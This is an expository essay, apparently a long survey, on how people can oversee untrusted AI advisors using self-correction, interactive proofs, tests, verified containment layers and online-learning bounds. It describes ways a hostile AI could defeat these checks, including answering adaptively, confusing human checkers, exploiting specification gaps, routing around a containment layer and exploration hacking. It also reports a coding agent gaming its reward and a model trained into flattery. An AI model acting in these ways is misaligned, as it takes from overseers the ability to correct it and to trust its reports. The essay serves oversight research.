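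One of their methods is for quantities that are nearly linear in n numerical features. The overseer draws two points that lie on a straight line with x, each uniformly random over the whole range when taken alone. The overseer then extends the line through the model's two answers to estimate the value at x, repeats this with new points, and takes the median. The number of questions doesn't grow with n, and the overseer needs no labelled data. The subtraction trick fails here because real measurements don't wrap around, so x − r may lie outside the range of possible inputs or in a corner where the attacker has corrupted the model. Asking about inputs close to x is no better, since the attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood.

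This method loses precision. To guarantee a prediction within δ of the ideal one, both the model and the linear formula must be within δ/(20n) of the truth on most inputs, where n is the number of features. With 50 features, a guarantee to within $1,000 requires accuracy to within $1. The attacker still controls the prediction within that $1,000 margin. A refined version removes any systematic bias if the noise in the true data isn't malicious. The method also works for polynomials if it uses more points on the line, but the loss of precision grows very quickly with the degree, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that some such growth is unavoidable.

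The remaining family consists of functions of yes-or-no features. Each is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity indicates whether an even or odd number of certain features are "yes". The method requires every weight to be either zero or fairly large, which holds for shallow decision trees. The overseer questions the suspect model to find the parities with large weights, then estimates those weights from fresh labelled data. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parities, so the attacker's choices have almost no effect on the result.

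Goldwasser and colleagues assume nothing about the supplier's aims, and the overseer can measure the model's average accuracy on a random sample. They do assume that the true function belongs to one of these families and that inputs are uniformly random. These environmental assumptions are demanding. Tax returns are far from uniformly random, and nobody has shown that fraud is close to a low-degree polynomial. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because if the answers have no structure, questioning the model takes at least as much work as training a new one. They leave open whether the method would work for broader families that are common in real data, and whether reading the model's code or parameters would help.

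### A program that remembers

Self-correction appears to work for every program with a low error rate, but it assumes that the agent's answer P(x) depends only on the question x and not on earlier questions. Mori and Itoh state this assumption explicitly, and Goldwasser and colleagues likewise define a model as a function.

An advisor that remembers earlier questions can defeat the corrector. Suppose it knows that the overseer wants f(20). It answers every test question honestly. When it is asked for f(64) and then f(84), it recognizes the difference of 20 and adds 1 to its second answer. The overseer computes 79 − 45 = 34, which is wrong. All five runs give 34, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look especially safe.

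An overseer who has the program can make this assumption true by starting a fresh copy for each question, with no memory of the other questions and no clock or network connection. Each copy then sees one random number and cannot tell what it is for. Someone who uses the advisor through a company's server has to trust the company to do this. Splitting the questions between rival advisors works only if the rivals cannot coordinate. *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1989) treated programs whose answers depend on earlier questions as a separate problem.

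### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof works even against an advisor that remembers and adapts. Suppose there are two computer networks, A and B. A is a ring of six machines and B is two separate rings of three. Every machine has two cables in both networks, so counting cables does not tell them apart. The advisor says that the networks are really different, meaning that no renaming of the machines turns A into B. If a renaming did exist, it would be a certificate, but it is much less obvious what text could prove that none exists. With six machines anyone can see the answer, but the following protocol also works for networks of thousands:

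1. The overseer secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B, renames the machines at random and sends the result to the advisor.
2. The advisor says which network it came from.
3. The overseer rejects the claim at the first wrong answer and accepts it after 20 right ones.

If the networks differ, an advisor with enough computing power can always answer correctly. If they are the same network under different names, the renamed copy contains no information about the coin toss, so even an advisor with unlimited computing power can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly in 20 rounds in a row is 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. Remembering earlier rounds doesn't improve the odds, because each coin toss is independent of the others.

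The protocol therefore needs no assumption about the advisor's aims, ability, memory or consistency. But the coin has to be fair and secret, and the overseer has to follow the steps correctly. An advisor that could read the overseer's computer would see the coin and win every round. A hostile advisor can answer wrongly on purpose, in which case the overseer rejects a true claim and is back at the baseline.

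Interactive proofs cover many more problems than certificates are known to cover. As *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* recounts, Adi Shamir proved that they exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. An advisor can therefore use one to prove that no short delivery route exists. The overseer's work stays quick, but the advisor may need an impractically long time to compute its replies. A program checker is more restricted, because the program under test must act as the advisor and can only output values of f.

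### When a person does the checking

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask what remains of these guarantees when the overseer is a person who gets tired and makes mistakes. In their main example, a language model proposes a conference schedule and says it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that Lee's two sessions must not overlap, then repeatedly picks one at random and checks it against the records.

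The method requires two numbers: q, the highest probability that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c, the lowest probability that the person does a check correctly. A false claim then passes each round with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1, divides it by this bound after every pass, and rejects the claim after any failure. The organiser accepts the claim only if the score reaches 20. The expected score of a false claim never rises, so the chance of accepting one is at most 5%, however the model adapts its answers.

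If a schedule has 100 requirements and a single conflict, checking one requirement at random misses the conflict 99% of the time. An organiser who does 90% of checks correctly needs 332 random checks to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and miss the conflict at most 1% of the time. More checks also make a correct schedule more likely to be rejected, because any mistake may cause a rejection. Even an organiser who makes only one mistake in a thousand checks needs 299 random checks to reach the same 5%, and a correct schedule is then guaranteed only a 74% chance of being accepted.

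Random checks are far more efficient when any error affects many of the possible checks. Suppose the advisor says that the product of matrices A and B is C. The overseer picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less arithmetic than multiplying A by B. If any entry of C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with one full multiplication by hand, aiming to accept at most 5% of wrong answers and at least 90% of correct ones. The five checks meet both targets, with bounds of 3.3% and 91.1%. The full multiplication misses the 5% target, at 6.2%, because the person makes too many mistakes. But the person's error rates are assumed, and halving the assumed mental load of the full multiplication would let it meet both targets too. Nobody has measured how reliably people carry out such checks.

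Probing questions alone do not give this protection. Zhang and colleagues also ran dialogues in which one language model defended an answer and another questioned it freely, with no known chance of catching an error. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of the wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to defend, and 9% when Sonnet was also told to keep up a convincing defence against a smaller model. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with no instruction to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of its right ones.

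The guarantee for human checkers also depends on c holding no matter what the advisor writes. A hostile advisor could cite the correct records in a reply so confusing that the organiser misreads the times. Measuring how often people succeed with ordinary replies would not reveal this. The organiser can avoid the problem by looking up the two sessions directly without reading the reply, but for the schedule that means checking without the advisor's help.

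## Code: tests, specifications and limits on effects

The self-correcting methods work for functions like multiplication, where an equation links the answers to different questions. A payroll program has no such equation, but an overseer can run the program on examples before relying on it, write down part of what it should do, and restrict what it can access or change.

### What tests miss

Suppose an advisor writes a program that goes wrong on one input in a million. The overseer tries 10,000 random inputs and knows the right answer to each. The chance that all of them miss the fault is

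(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

so the faulty program passes about 99% of the time. A 95% chance of catching the fault takes about 3 million tests. A service that handles 10 million requests a day would run into it about ten times a day.

This calculation assumes the fault is accidental. An author who has seen a fixed set of tests can write a program that is right on those inputs and wrong on others. Drawing fresh tests in secret prevents this, but the author still decides how rare the fault is. If the program fails on only one 20-digit input, any feasible amount of random testing will probably miss it.

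Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows how much easier accidental faults are to catch. He generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated machine on which one operation was forbidden. Of these, 1.6% were unsafe, meaning they would eventually perform the forbidden operation. Among the longest unsafe programs, running each for 8 steps missed 30%, 32 steps missed 0.2%, and 128 steps missed none.

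He also wrote a program by hand that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when he wrote, is that no such number exists. The program passed a test of a million steps, and nobody could say whether a longer test would ever catch it.

### Tests as a grading standard

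AI developers have relied heavily on tests to measure how well their models write code. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark from 2024, has 500 problems from open-source projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and has to write a change that passes tests the model cannot see. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. Engineers audited 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed.

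A test that rejects good answers loses the overseer some benefit but does no harm. The audit's other finding is more worrying for anyone who relies on a passing result. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes that the hidden tests required. A hidden test measures skill only if the model did not see the answer in training, which is an assumption about the agent.

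OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. These tests were unsound even though their writers had no reason to favour the model.

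Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, tried a stricter standard. Its benchmark, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a project's maintainer would merge the change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with criteria written by maintainers, covering side effects on other features, style and the project's conventions. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) adds larger tasks and more demanding criteria, some of which are blocking, so a change that fails one of them scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, while a model called SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%.

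The maintainers' criteria are closer than a set of tests to what an overseer wants, but they cover only what the maintainers thought of. The scores also measure models doing ordinary work, so an advisor could have an excellent average while trying to get one particular bad change accepted.

### Proving that a program meets a specification

A specification is a precise statement of what a correct answer must satisfy. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, it has two parts: the result is at least as large as every number in the list, and the result is itself in the list. The program stores the first number as m, reads the others in turn, and replaces m whenever it meets a larger one. To prove the program correct, we need a statement that stays true while it runs, here "m is the largest number read so far", and three facts about it:

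1. The statement is true at the start, when the program has read one number.
2. If it is true before the program reads a number, it is true afterwards, because m changes exactly when the new number is larger.
3. When the program has read the whole list, the statement implies both parts of the specification.

These facts cover every list, including any that a million tests would miss. Verification languages such as Dafny turn a program and its specification into logical statements of this kind and search for proofs automatically.

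George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applied the idea to programs from untrusted suppliers. The receiving computer sets a safety policy, for example that the program may read only certain parts of memory. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiving computer works out from the program itself what must be proved, checks that the proof establishes it, and runs the program only if the proof is valid. It doesn't need to know who the supplier is. If someone alters the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. Necula used the method for packet filters, small programs that decide which network traffic to let through, and they ran faster than filters made safe by other techniques.

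The proof covers only what the policy mentions. A packet filter that respects the memory rules can still let the wrong traffic through. If the specification for the largest number lacked its second part, a program could satisfy it by always returning the largest number the computer can store. Even with both parts, the specification does not limit how long the program takes or forbid it to send the list to somebody else. Larger programs have many more requirements, some of which users may notice only when a program violates them. Cognition reports that coding agents still struggle with unstated constraints, which would also be missing from a specification.

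AI systems can now write both the programs and the proofs, as Claude did for the proof checker con-leche. In *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026), Claude models also wrote much of the specification. The program to be verified was PocketFlow, a small framework that carries out the actions an AI agent requests. In four runs covering two agents, Dafny accepted every final proof, checking each in less than three seconds. Moon and Varshney also tested whether the specifications were empty, for example by removing most of a proof and confirming that Dafny then rejected it.

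One specification passed all of this despite a gap. The models had to fill in a template, which had no field for some of what one agent did. When the model writing the specification could see the agent's code, it left the nearest field blank. The safety requirement applied to every entry in that field, so with no entries it was automatically true. In the same way, "every file on the record is approved" is true if nobody keeps a record. When the model could not see the code, it used the field as a stand-in, and the requirement had some content. Nothing suggests that the model meant to deceive, but a hostile one could leave such gaps deliberately. The overseer therefore has to read an AI-written specification as carefully as the definitions behind a Lean theorem.

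### Limits on what an agent can do

Moon and Varshney's main result doesn't require anyone to understand the AI's plans. A verified layer stands between the AI and the computer and carries out only permitted actions. In the PocketFlow case, the agent may read files only inside one folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. The proof treats the AI as a procedure that can return any request of the permitted types. The theorem makes two assumptions:

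- An abstract model of the layer obeys the policy for every possible sequence of requests.
- The detailed model of the layer starts in a state that matches the abstract one, and each of its steps matches an abstract step with the same request. If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the detailed one.

Under these assumptions, the layer obeys the policy whatever the AI requests. The two models match at the start, and if they match after some number of requests, they also match after the next one, by the second assumption. The entire run therefore corresponds to a run of the abstract model, which obeys the policy by the first assumption. Dafny verified both assumptions for PocketFlow.

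Applying this to a real computer also requires assuming that everything the agent can do to the outside world goes through the layer. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity, and Dafny cannot prove it. A flaw in the operating system could provide a way round the layer, and they mention one in Linux that had existed for nearly a decade before anyone disclosed it. The theorem's guarantee does not weaken as AI becomes more capable, as they emphasise, but a more capable system would be better at finding a way round the layer, which makes effect exclusivity harder to maintain.

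The guarantee also depends on the list of permitted actions being narrow. If the list includes "run any command", the layer protects almost nothing. And the layer doesn't restrict what the AI tells people, so an advisor that can only read files in one folder can still persuade the user to delete them.

Refusing a request is usually safe for an agent that reads files, but the operator of a power grid cannot simply do nothing. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, deal with systems that have to keep acting, such as a household battery or a group of power stations. A trusted solver can find a permitted action at every step, but it is slow. An untrusted AI therefore drafts several steps at once, and a controller handles the draft as follows:

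1. A verifier simulates the draft and cuts it off before the first step that would break a constraint.
2. The controller keeps the longest remaining part whose cost is acceptable, and carries it out.
3. If nothing remains, it takes one step from the solver instead.

Every action the controller takes then satisfies the constraints, whatever the AI proposes, provided that the verifier is exact and the solver can always supply a permitted action. The AI model Gemma-4-12B broke a constraint in 98% of runs when it controlled a simulated battery directly, and in none with the controller in between. Zhou and colleagues also tested an attacker with full knowledge of the controller. It caused no violations, but it forced the controller to use the solver at every step, which eliminated the gain in speed.

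A permitted plan can still be bad. With the verifier alone, plans drafted from a simple forecast cost 44.5% more than the solver's. Adding a learned estimate of future costs to guide the second step cut the excess to 0.6%, and the controller used the solver 60% less often. The operator would have used the solver without the AI, so this excess counts as harm under the definition given at the start.

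There is a bound on the excess cost too. Let V be what the solver would spend from the start of an accepted draft to the end of the run, τ the tolerated excess as a fraction, and ε the largest error in the controller's estimates of V. If the solver's own steps add no excess, then

excess cost ≤ Σ τV + (2 + τ) × ε × (number of accepted drafts)

where the sum runs over the accepted drafts. Suppose the controller accepts three drafts, at points where V is $1,000, $600 and $300, with τ = 4% and ε = $10. The excess is at most $76 + $61.20 = $137.20.

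The weak point is ε, which Zhou and colleagues measure on past runs of the solver. The AI's drafts influence which states the system reaches, so a hostile AI could steer it towards states where the estimates are worse. The guarantee about cost therefore depends partly on what the advisor does, unlike the guarantee about constraints, which holds for every advisor. Zhou and colleagues trained an attacker to propose expensive but permitted plans, and the excess cost stayed within the bound, but a better attacker might find larger errors.

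### Why no filter is perfect

These two systems check each action as it comes. Approving a whole program once, in advance, would be simpler, but Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no algorithm can do this correctly for every agent and environment. For any program P, we can build an agent that runs P and misbehaves if and only if P stops. An algorithm that could always determine whether an agent ever misbehaves could therefore determine whether any program stops. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

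Pérez-Acle proves that some safe programs have no certificate of their safety, not even one that is hard to find. An unsafe program always has a certificate that it is unsafe, which is the number of steps after which it performs the forbidden operation. But for any sound system of safety certificates, someone can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would be unsafe and the system would have certified it wrongly. A sound system therefore contains no certificate for this program, so the program searches forever and is safe.

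A time limit makes the question decidable, because the filter can run the program until the time is up. Pérez-Acle shows that a filter that is always right cannot be much faster than this in the worst case. A program can run the filter on itself and then do the opposite of what the filter predicts, so the filter is wrong if it finishes early enough for the program to act within the time limit.

Nayebi is more optimistic about short periods, stating that a randomised check can quickly decide whether an agent has exactly zero probability of misbehaving within them. This seems too strong. An agent that acts randomly might misbehave in only one run in a million, which a modest number of test runs would probably miss. Distinguishing such a small probability from zero is, in general, as hard as the NP-complete problems. A feasible number of runs can show that misbehaviour is rare, but not that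 its probability is zero.

The impossibility results concern filters that must give the right verdict on every program. They don't rule out a conservative filter, which may reject safe programs but never accepts an unsafe one. The simplest example accepts a program only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in its text. It rejects some harmless programs, such as those that contain the operation in a part that never runs. Pérez-Acle gives a working example, the Linux verifier for eBPF programs, which extend the core of the operating system. Proof-carrying code is another, since it rejects every program that arrives without a valid proof.

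The share of safe programs that a filter rejects varies. On tiny simulated machines with three internal states, the simplest filter accepted 71.9% of the safe ones, but with five states it accepted only 47.3%. More careful methods certified 98.2% of all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions, with no errors. Rejecting a safe program leaves the overseer at the baseline. Most tasks can be done by many different programs, so a helpful advisor can often rewrite a rejected program in a form the filter accepts.

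The PocketFlow layer avoids the problem because it only has to check whether the file in the current request is inside the permitted folder, which doesn't require predicting what a program will do.

### When correct advice helps an attacker

Correct advice can still do harm if an opponent sees it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker. An AI with more knowledge or computing power gives advice that both players see.

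In an invented example, a defender can guard only one of two servers, A and B. She loses 3 if an attack on A succeeds, 1 if an attack on B succeeds, and nothing if the attacked server is guarded. Her best strategy is to guard A three quarters of the time. She then loses an average of 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 if A is attacked and 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 if B is attacked. If the attacker chooses A with probability q, she loses an average of 1 − q when she guards A and 3q when she guards B. The attacker's best strategy makes these equal, which gives q = 1/4.

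With thousands of options, finding the defender's best strategy can be hard. But an attacker who knows it can see which options she uses and which of his own work best against them. To find his best strategy, he then only has to solve linear equations like 1 − q = 3q. Mattsson and colleagues use this to prove that the following cannot all be true:

- In every game, the advice enables the defender to compute her best strategy.
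- In at least one game, the advice does not enable the attacker to compute his.
- Both players receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

The theorem covers almost all games of this kind, excluding only those with certain exact ties. It assumes that the attacker can solve linear equations and compute anything the defender can.

Whether public advice harms the defender depends on how the attacker would have played without it. If she follows the recommended strategy, she loses at most 0.75 on average, whatever he knows. Suppose that before the advice he always attacked A, because it was worth more, and she always guarded it. The advice then raises her average loss from 0 to 0.75.

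She could avoid this if the AI advised her privately, but then the AI would have to know who is asking. Mattsson and colleagues suggest vetting users, or asking questions that a genuine defender could answer more easily than an attacker. They acknowledge that an attacker might invent the answers or behave well until he gets what he wants.

Publishing only part of the information sometimes helps the defender more than publishing all of it. One of their games has four equally likely situations. In two of them, knowing the situation helps only the defender, and in the other two it helps only the attacker. If the AI always reveals the situation, the defender's average payoff is 1/2, the same as without advice. If it reveals the situation only when that helps her, her average payoff rises to 3/4 and the attacker learns nothing he can use.

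But silence can also reveal information. In another game, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without an AI, he launches a minor attack and her payoff is 2. Suppose she now has an honest AI that knows her strength, can prove it publicly, and always does what is best for her at that moment. If she is strong, the AI reveals this, the attacker stays away, and she gets 3. If the AI stays silent, he concludes that she is weak and launches a major attack, and she gets −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. It would have stayed at 2 if the AI could have committed in advance to staying silent whether she was strong or weak.

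## Many small decisions with quick feedback

For many tasks, nobody can build a checker or filter that stops bad answers before anyone acts on them, but a single bad answer does little harm and its effects soon show. The overseer can then act on the advice, see what happens, and retrain the advisor or rely on it less. *Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) formalizes this situation by assuming that no small group of decisions matters much, and that what matters is average behaviour over periods much longer than one round of gathering data and retraining. Autocomplete usually fits this description, but an advisor that can cause an irreversible error with one answer does not.

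### Learning which expert to follow

The idea comes from online learning, the theory of making a long series of decisions and learning from each result. Its standard problem is prediction with expert advice. For example, every day several experts predict whether it will rain, and the overseer hears them, makes a prediction, and then sees whether it rained. The experts may be ignorant or may be working together to mislead the overseer.

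Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, describe a simple method, the weighted majority algorithm:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. Predict whatever the experts with the larger total weight predict.
3. Once the outcome is known, multiply the weight of each expert who was wrong by 1 − η, where η is a number no larger than 1/2 that the overseer chose at the start.

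Here are three days with three experts and η = 1/2. The numbers in brackets are the weights each morning.

| Day | A | B | C | Overseer | Weather |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | rain (1) | dry (1) | dry (1) | dry | rain |
| 2 | rain (1) | rain (0.5) | dry (0.5) | rain | rain |
| 3 | dry (1) | rain (0.5) | rain (0.25) | dry | dry |

On day 3 A is right and the other two experts are wrong, but A now outweighs them combined, so the weighted vote is right. The weights then become 1, 0.25 and 0.125.

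The overseer can make only a limited number of mistakes. Whenever the overseer is wrong, experts holding at least half of the total weight were wrong too. With η = 1/2 their weights are halved, so the total falls by at least a quarter. But the total can never be smaller than the weight of the best expert. Suppose there are 16 experts, each starting with a weight of 1, and the best of them makes 10 mistakes. The total starts at 16 and can't fall below 1/1,024, the best expert's final weight, so the overseer can make at most 33 mistakes. This limit holds whatever the other 15 experts predict and whatever the weather does.

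The overseer can still make about twice as many mistakes as the best expert. Picking one expert at random each day, with probability proportional to weight, removes this factor of two. If each mistake costs 1, the expected regret over T days relative to the best of N experts is then at most

ηT + (ln N)/η

The first term is the regret from overreacting to chance errors, and the second is the regret from learning slowly. Setting η = √(ln N / T) balances them and gives a regret of at most 2√(T ln N). *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (2016) cites a tighter bound for a close variant, √(T ln N / 2), which is the best possible when N and T are both very large. For 10 experts and 10,000 days, this bound is about 107 more mistakes than the best expert makes. Adding 990 hostile experts raises it only to 186. The bound holds even if the experts know the current weights,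 as long as they cannot predict the overseer's random choice.

The guarantee is relative to the best expert, who may be poor. If the best of the 10 is wrong on 40% of 10,000 days, the overseer may be wrong about 4,107 times. To limit the harm, the overseer can include their own judgement as one of the experts. With one untrusted advisor, N is then 2, and the overseer expects to make at most 59 more mistakes in 10,000 days than they would by ignoring the advisor, whatever the advisor does.

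This requires the overseer to form their own judgement every day and learn afterwards whether it would have been right. The overseer can check both predictions against the weather, but when a patient takes a drug, the overseer can't observe what would have happened without it. The bound also compares the two on the same series of days, so it excludes any harm the advice causes by changing which problems come up later.

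An advisor with a long good record can also do a lot of damage before its weight falls. Suppose the overseer alone is right 80% of the time, and the advisor is perfect for 5,000 days and then always wrong. After those 5,000 days, the overseer's own judgement has been wrong 1,000 times and the advisor has never been wrong. The advisor needs another 1,250 days to reach the same number of mistakes as the overseer's own judgement, and the overseer mostly follows the advisor until then. This leads to about 1,000 more mistakes than the overseer would have made alone in that period, which cancels nearly everything gained in the good years. The bound still holds because it covers only the total number of mistakes.

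The choice of η matters against an expert who adapts. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, studied a forecaster with one honest expert and one malicious expert who knows every outcome in advance. The forecaster takes a weighted average of their predictions and multiplies an expert's weight by a fixed factor each time that expert is wrong. In their attack, the malicious expert lies when the two weights are equal, then tells the truth until the honest expert is wrong and the weights are equal again. If the honest expert is right 90% of the time and the factor is 1/2, the forecaster's average loss settles at 11.5%, compared with 10% from following the honest expert alone. A better attack might raise the loss further, but none can push the long-run average above 19%.

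If the forecaster instead reacts less strongly with each round, the average loss returns to 10% against every attack. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) notes that shrinking η like this achieves the √(T log N) rate even if the overseer doesn't know the number of rounds T in advance.

### Stakes and latency

Christiano's version replaces the experts with an AI that its developers keep retraining. It receives inputs x[1] to x[T] and produces outputs y[1] to y[T]. Three quantities describe the task:

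- U[t](y) is the expected utility if the AI outputs y at step t and an aligned system, one that does what people want, makes every later decision.
- ρ, the stakes, is the largest possible difference in U[t] between two outputs.
- k, the latency, is the delay before feedback matters: developers can train on all data up to step t before the decision at step t + k.

The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of an aligned model's, where O means "up to a constant factor".

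Defining U this way splits the total loss into losses from single decisions. Suppose aligned decisions throughout would be worth 100. The first actual decision reduces this to 98, even if all later ones are aligned. The second leaves the value at 98, and the third reduces it to 93. These losses of 2, 0 and 5 add up to the total loss of 7. Each is at most ρ, so the reasoning about experts also applies here, with the aligned model in place of the best expert.

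Ignoring the constant, the bound for ρ = 1, T = 10,000 and k = 10 is 1 × 10 × √10,000 = 1,000, or 10% of the 10,000 at stake. With k = 100, the bound is 10,000, which is useless because nobody could lose more than that. The bound as a share of the total at stake is k/√T, so with k = 100 it takes a million decisions to get back to 10%.

Suppose the advisor behaves perfectly for 9,000 decisions and then gives the worst possible answer every time. Feedback on the first bad answer has no effect until k decisions later, so the advisor can do about ρk of damage even if the first retraining fixes it completely. The damage is about 10 in the first example and 100 in the second. The full bound is √T times larger, which allows for training that needs many corrections.

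Real latencies can be very large when an AI makes many decisions at once. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from which suggestions people accept. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, and each update took 1.5 to 2 hours, so k was at least 25 million. If each bad suggestion wastes one second, a model that suddenly turned bad could waste about 7,000 hours of people's time before the first correction. Taken literally, Christiano's formula would give no information about this system for more than 4,000 years. Sharper bounds for delayed feedback grow more slowly with k, and they matter most for forecasts that resolve late.

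A ρ of one second is also too low if accepting some suggestion could open a security hole. The stakes have to cover the worst output in every situation the advisor can bring about. Deleting a backup does almost no harm if all later decisions are good, but afterwards one bad command can destroy the only copy of the data. A series of nearly harmless steps can therefore turn a low-stakes task into a high-stakes one.

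### Correct feedback

Christiano's argument assumes at first that the developers can compute U[t] exactly. He admits that they can't, because the best decision may depend on facts that nobody learns for years, so he settles for decisions that the developers expect to be as good as the aligned model's. The argument also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources.

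Errors in the feedback change the bound considerably. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply the low-stakes setting to an AI that does research inside an AI company. Two AI debaters argue over whether its answers are true, a model imitating human judges picks the winner, and the developers keep retraining on the results. If the system still gets a share ε′ of cases wrong after successful training, the bound becomes

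O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

With ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 5%, again ignoring constants, the two terms are 1,000 and 500 over 10,000 decisions, and 10,000 and 50,000 over a million. The average loss per decision no longer falls towards zero, and after enough decisions almost all of the bound comes from errors that retraining cannot remove.

Buhl and colleagues assume that each remaining error is as harmful as possible, and ask how many errors the system would need to make to sabotage a piece of research. To stop errors from adding up, the AI works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and the developers reset everything after it returns its paper. This protection fails if separate runs can coordinate. Buhl and colleagues don't think the whole argument is strong with current techniques.

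A model can learn to exploit gaps in its feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor retrained a coding agent on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Training originally discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The agent learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures did not count against it. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. The developers noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward. In both cases the agent's behaviour determined which of its failures counted in training, so the feedback was no longer independent of the advisor.

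Sometimes people sincerely reward the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which OpenAI thinks helped cause the problem. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked the new model, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the behaviour was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

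That is a short delay for a product of this size. But people looking at the model's behaviour prompted the correction, and more training on the same ratings would probably have made the flattery worse. Fast retraining helps only if the feedback signal worsens when the behaviour does.

A commenter on Christiano's post raised a related difficulty. When stakes are low, the AI can adapt safely to new kinds of question as they arrive, so it never has to generalise far from what it has already seen. But the training signal must generalise, because it has to be right about the new questions from the start. If an advisor trained on adult patients starts receiving questions about children, its developers can retrain it on those cases only if someone already knows which answers about children were good.

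### Training that finds the better policy

Even perfect feedback helps only if training can use it to improve decisions. The √T guarantee for gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, applies to convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a bowl and steps downhill lead to the lowest point. A neural network's loss isn't convex, and Christiano's argument for that case is informal. He argues that if gradient descent misses the best solution, this holds back aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best aligned model that training can find.

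Another commenter objected that the relevant comparison may be with whatever people would use instead of the AI, such as human judgement. A shortfall from the best learnable model is different from harm, because an overseer can perform almost as well as that model and still do worse than by ignoring the AI.

Christiano said he would revise his view if experiments contradicted it, and there is now some evidence that they do. Neural networks trained on changing data gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, trace this to two traps. Some units saturate and stop responding to training, and others become copies of each other, so the network behaves like a smaller one. Gradient descent does not escape these states by itself, but changes to the network's design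 can help it do so.

In experiments on four benchmarks, *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that the loss of a network's ability to learn depends heavily on how abruptly the task changes, and that networks stay able to learn for longer when the change is gradual. This is reassuring for most everyday advice, but less so when an overseer needs the advisor to adapt to an abrupt change such as a financial crash.

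An advisor with bad aims could also resist training. Buhl and colleagues describe one form of this, called exploration hacking, in which the model avoids trying certain high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. They require evidence that this is not happening and say that nobody yet knows how to get it robustly. So although low stakes are a condition on the task, relying on retraining to correct the advisor also requires assuming that the advisor won't resist it. The experts bound doesn't need this assumption because the overseer changes only how much weight it gives each advisor, and an advisor can't block that change.

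### Slow deterioration

One reader of Christiano's post later wrote that existing techniques were good enough to declare low-stakes alignment solved. The developers at Cursor and OpenAI fixed their problems quickly, but people could recognise those faults once they looked. Christiano warned that low stakes do not make a world safe. Even in a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days, he wrote, things could still get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand".

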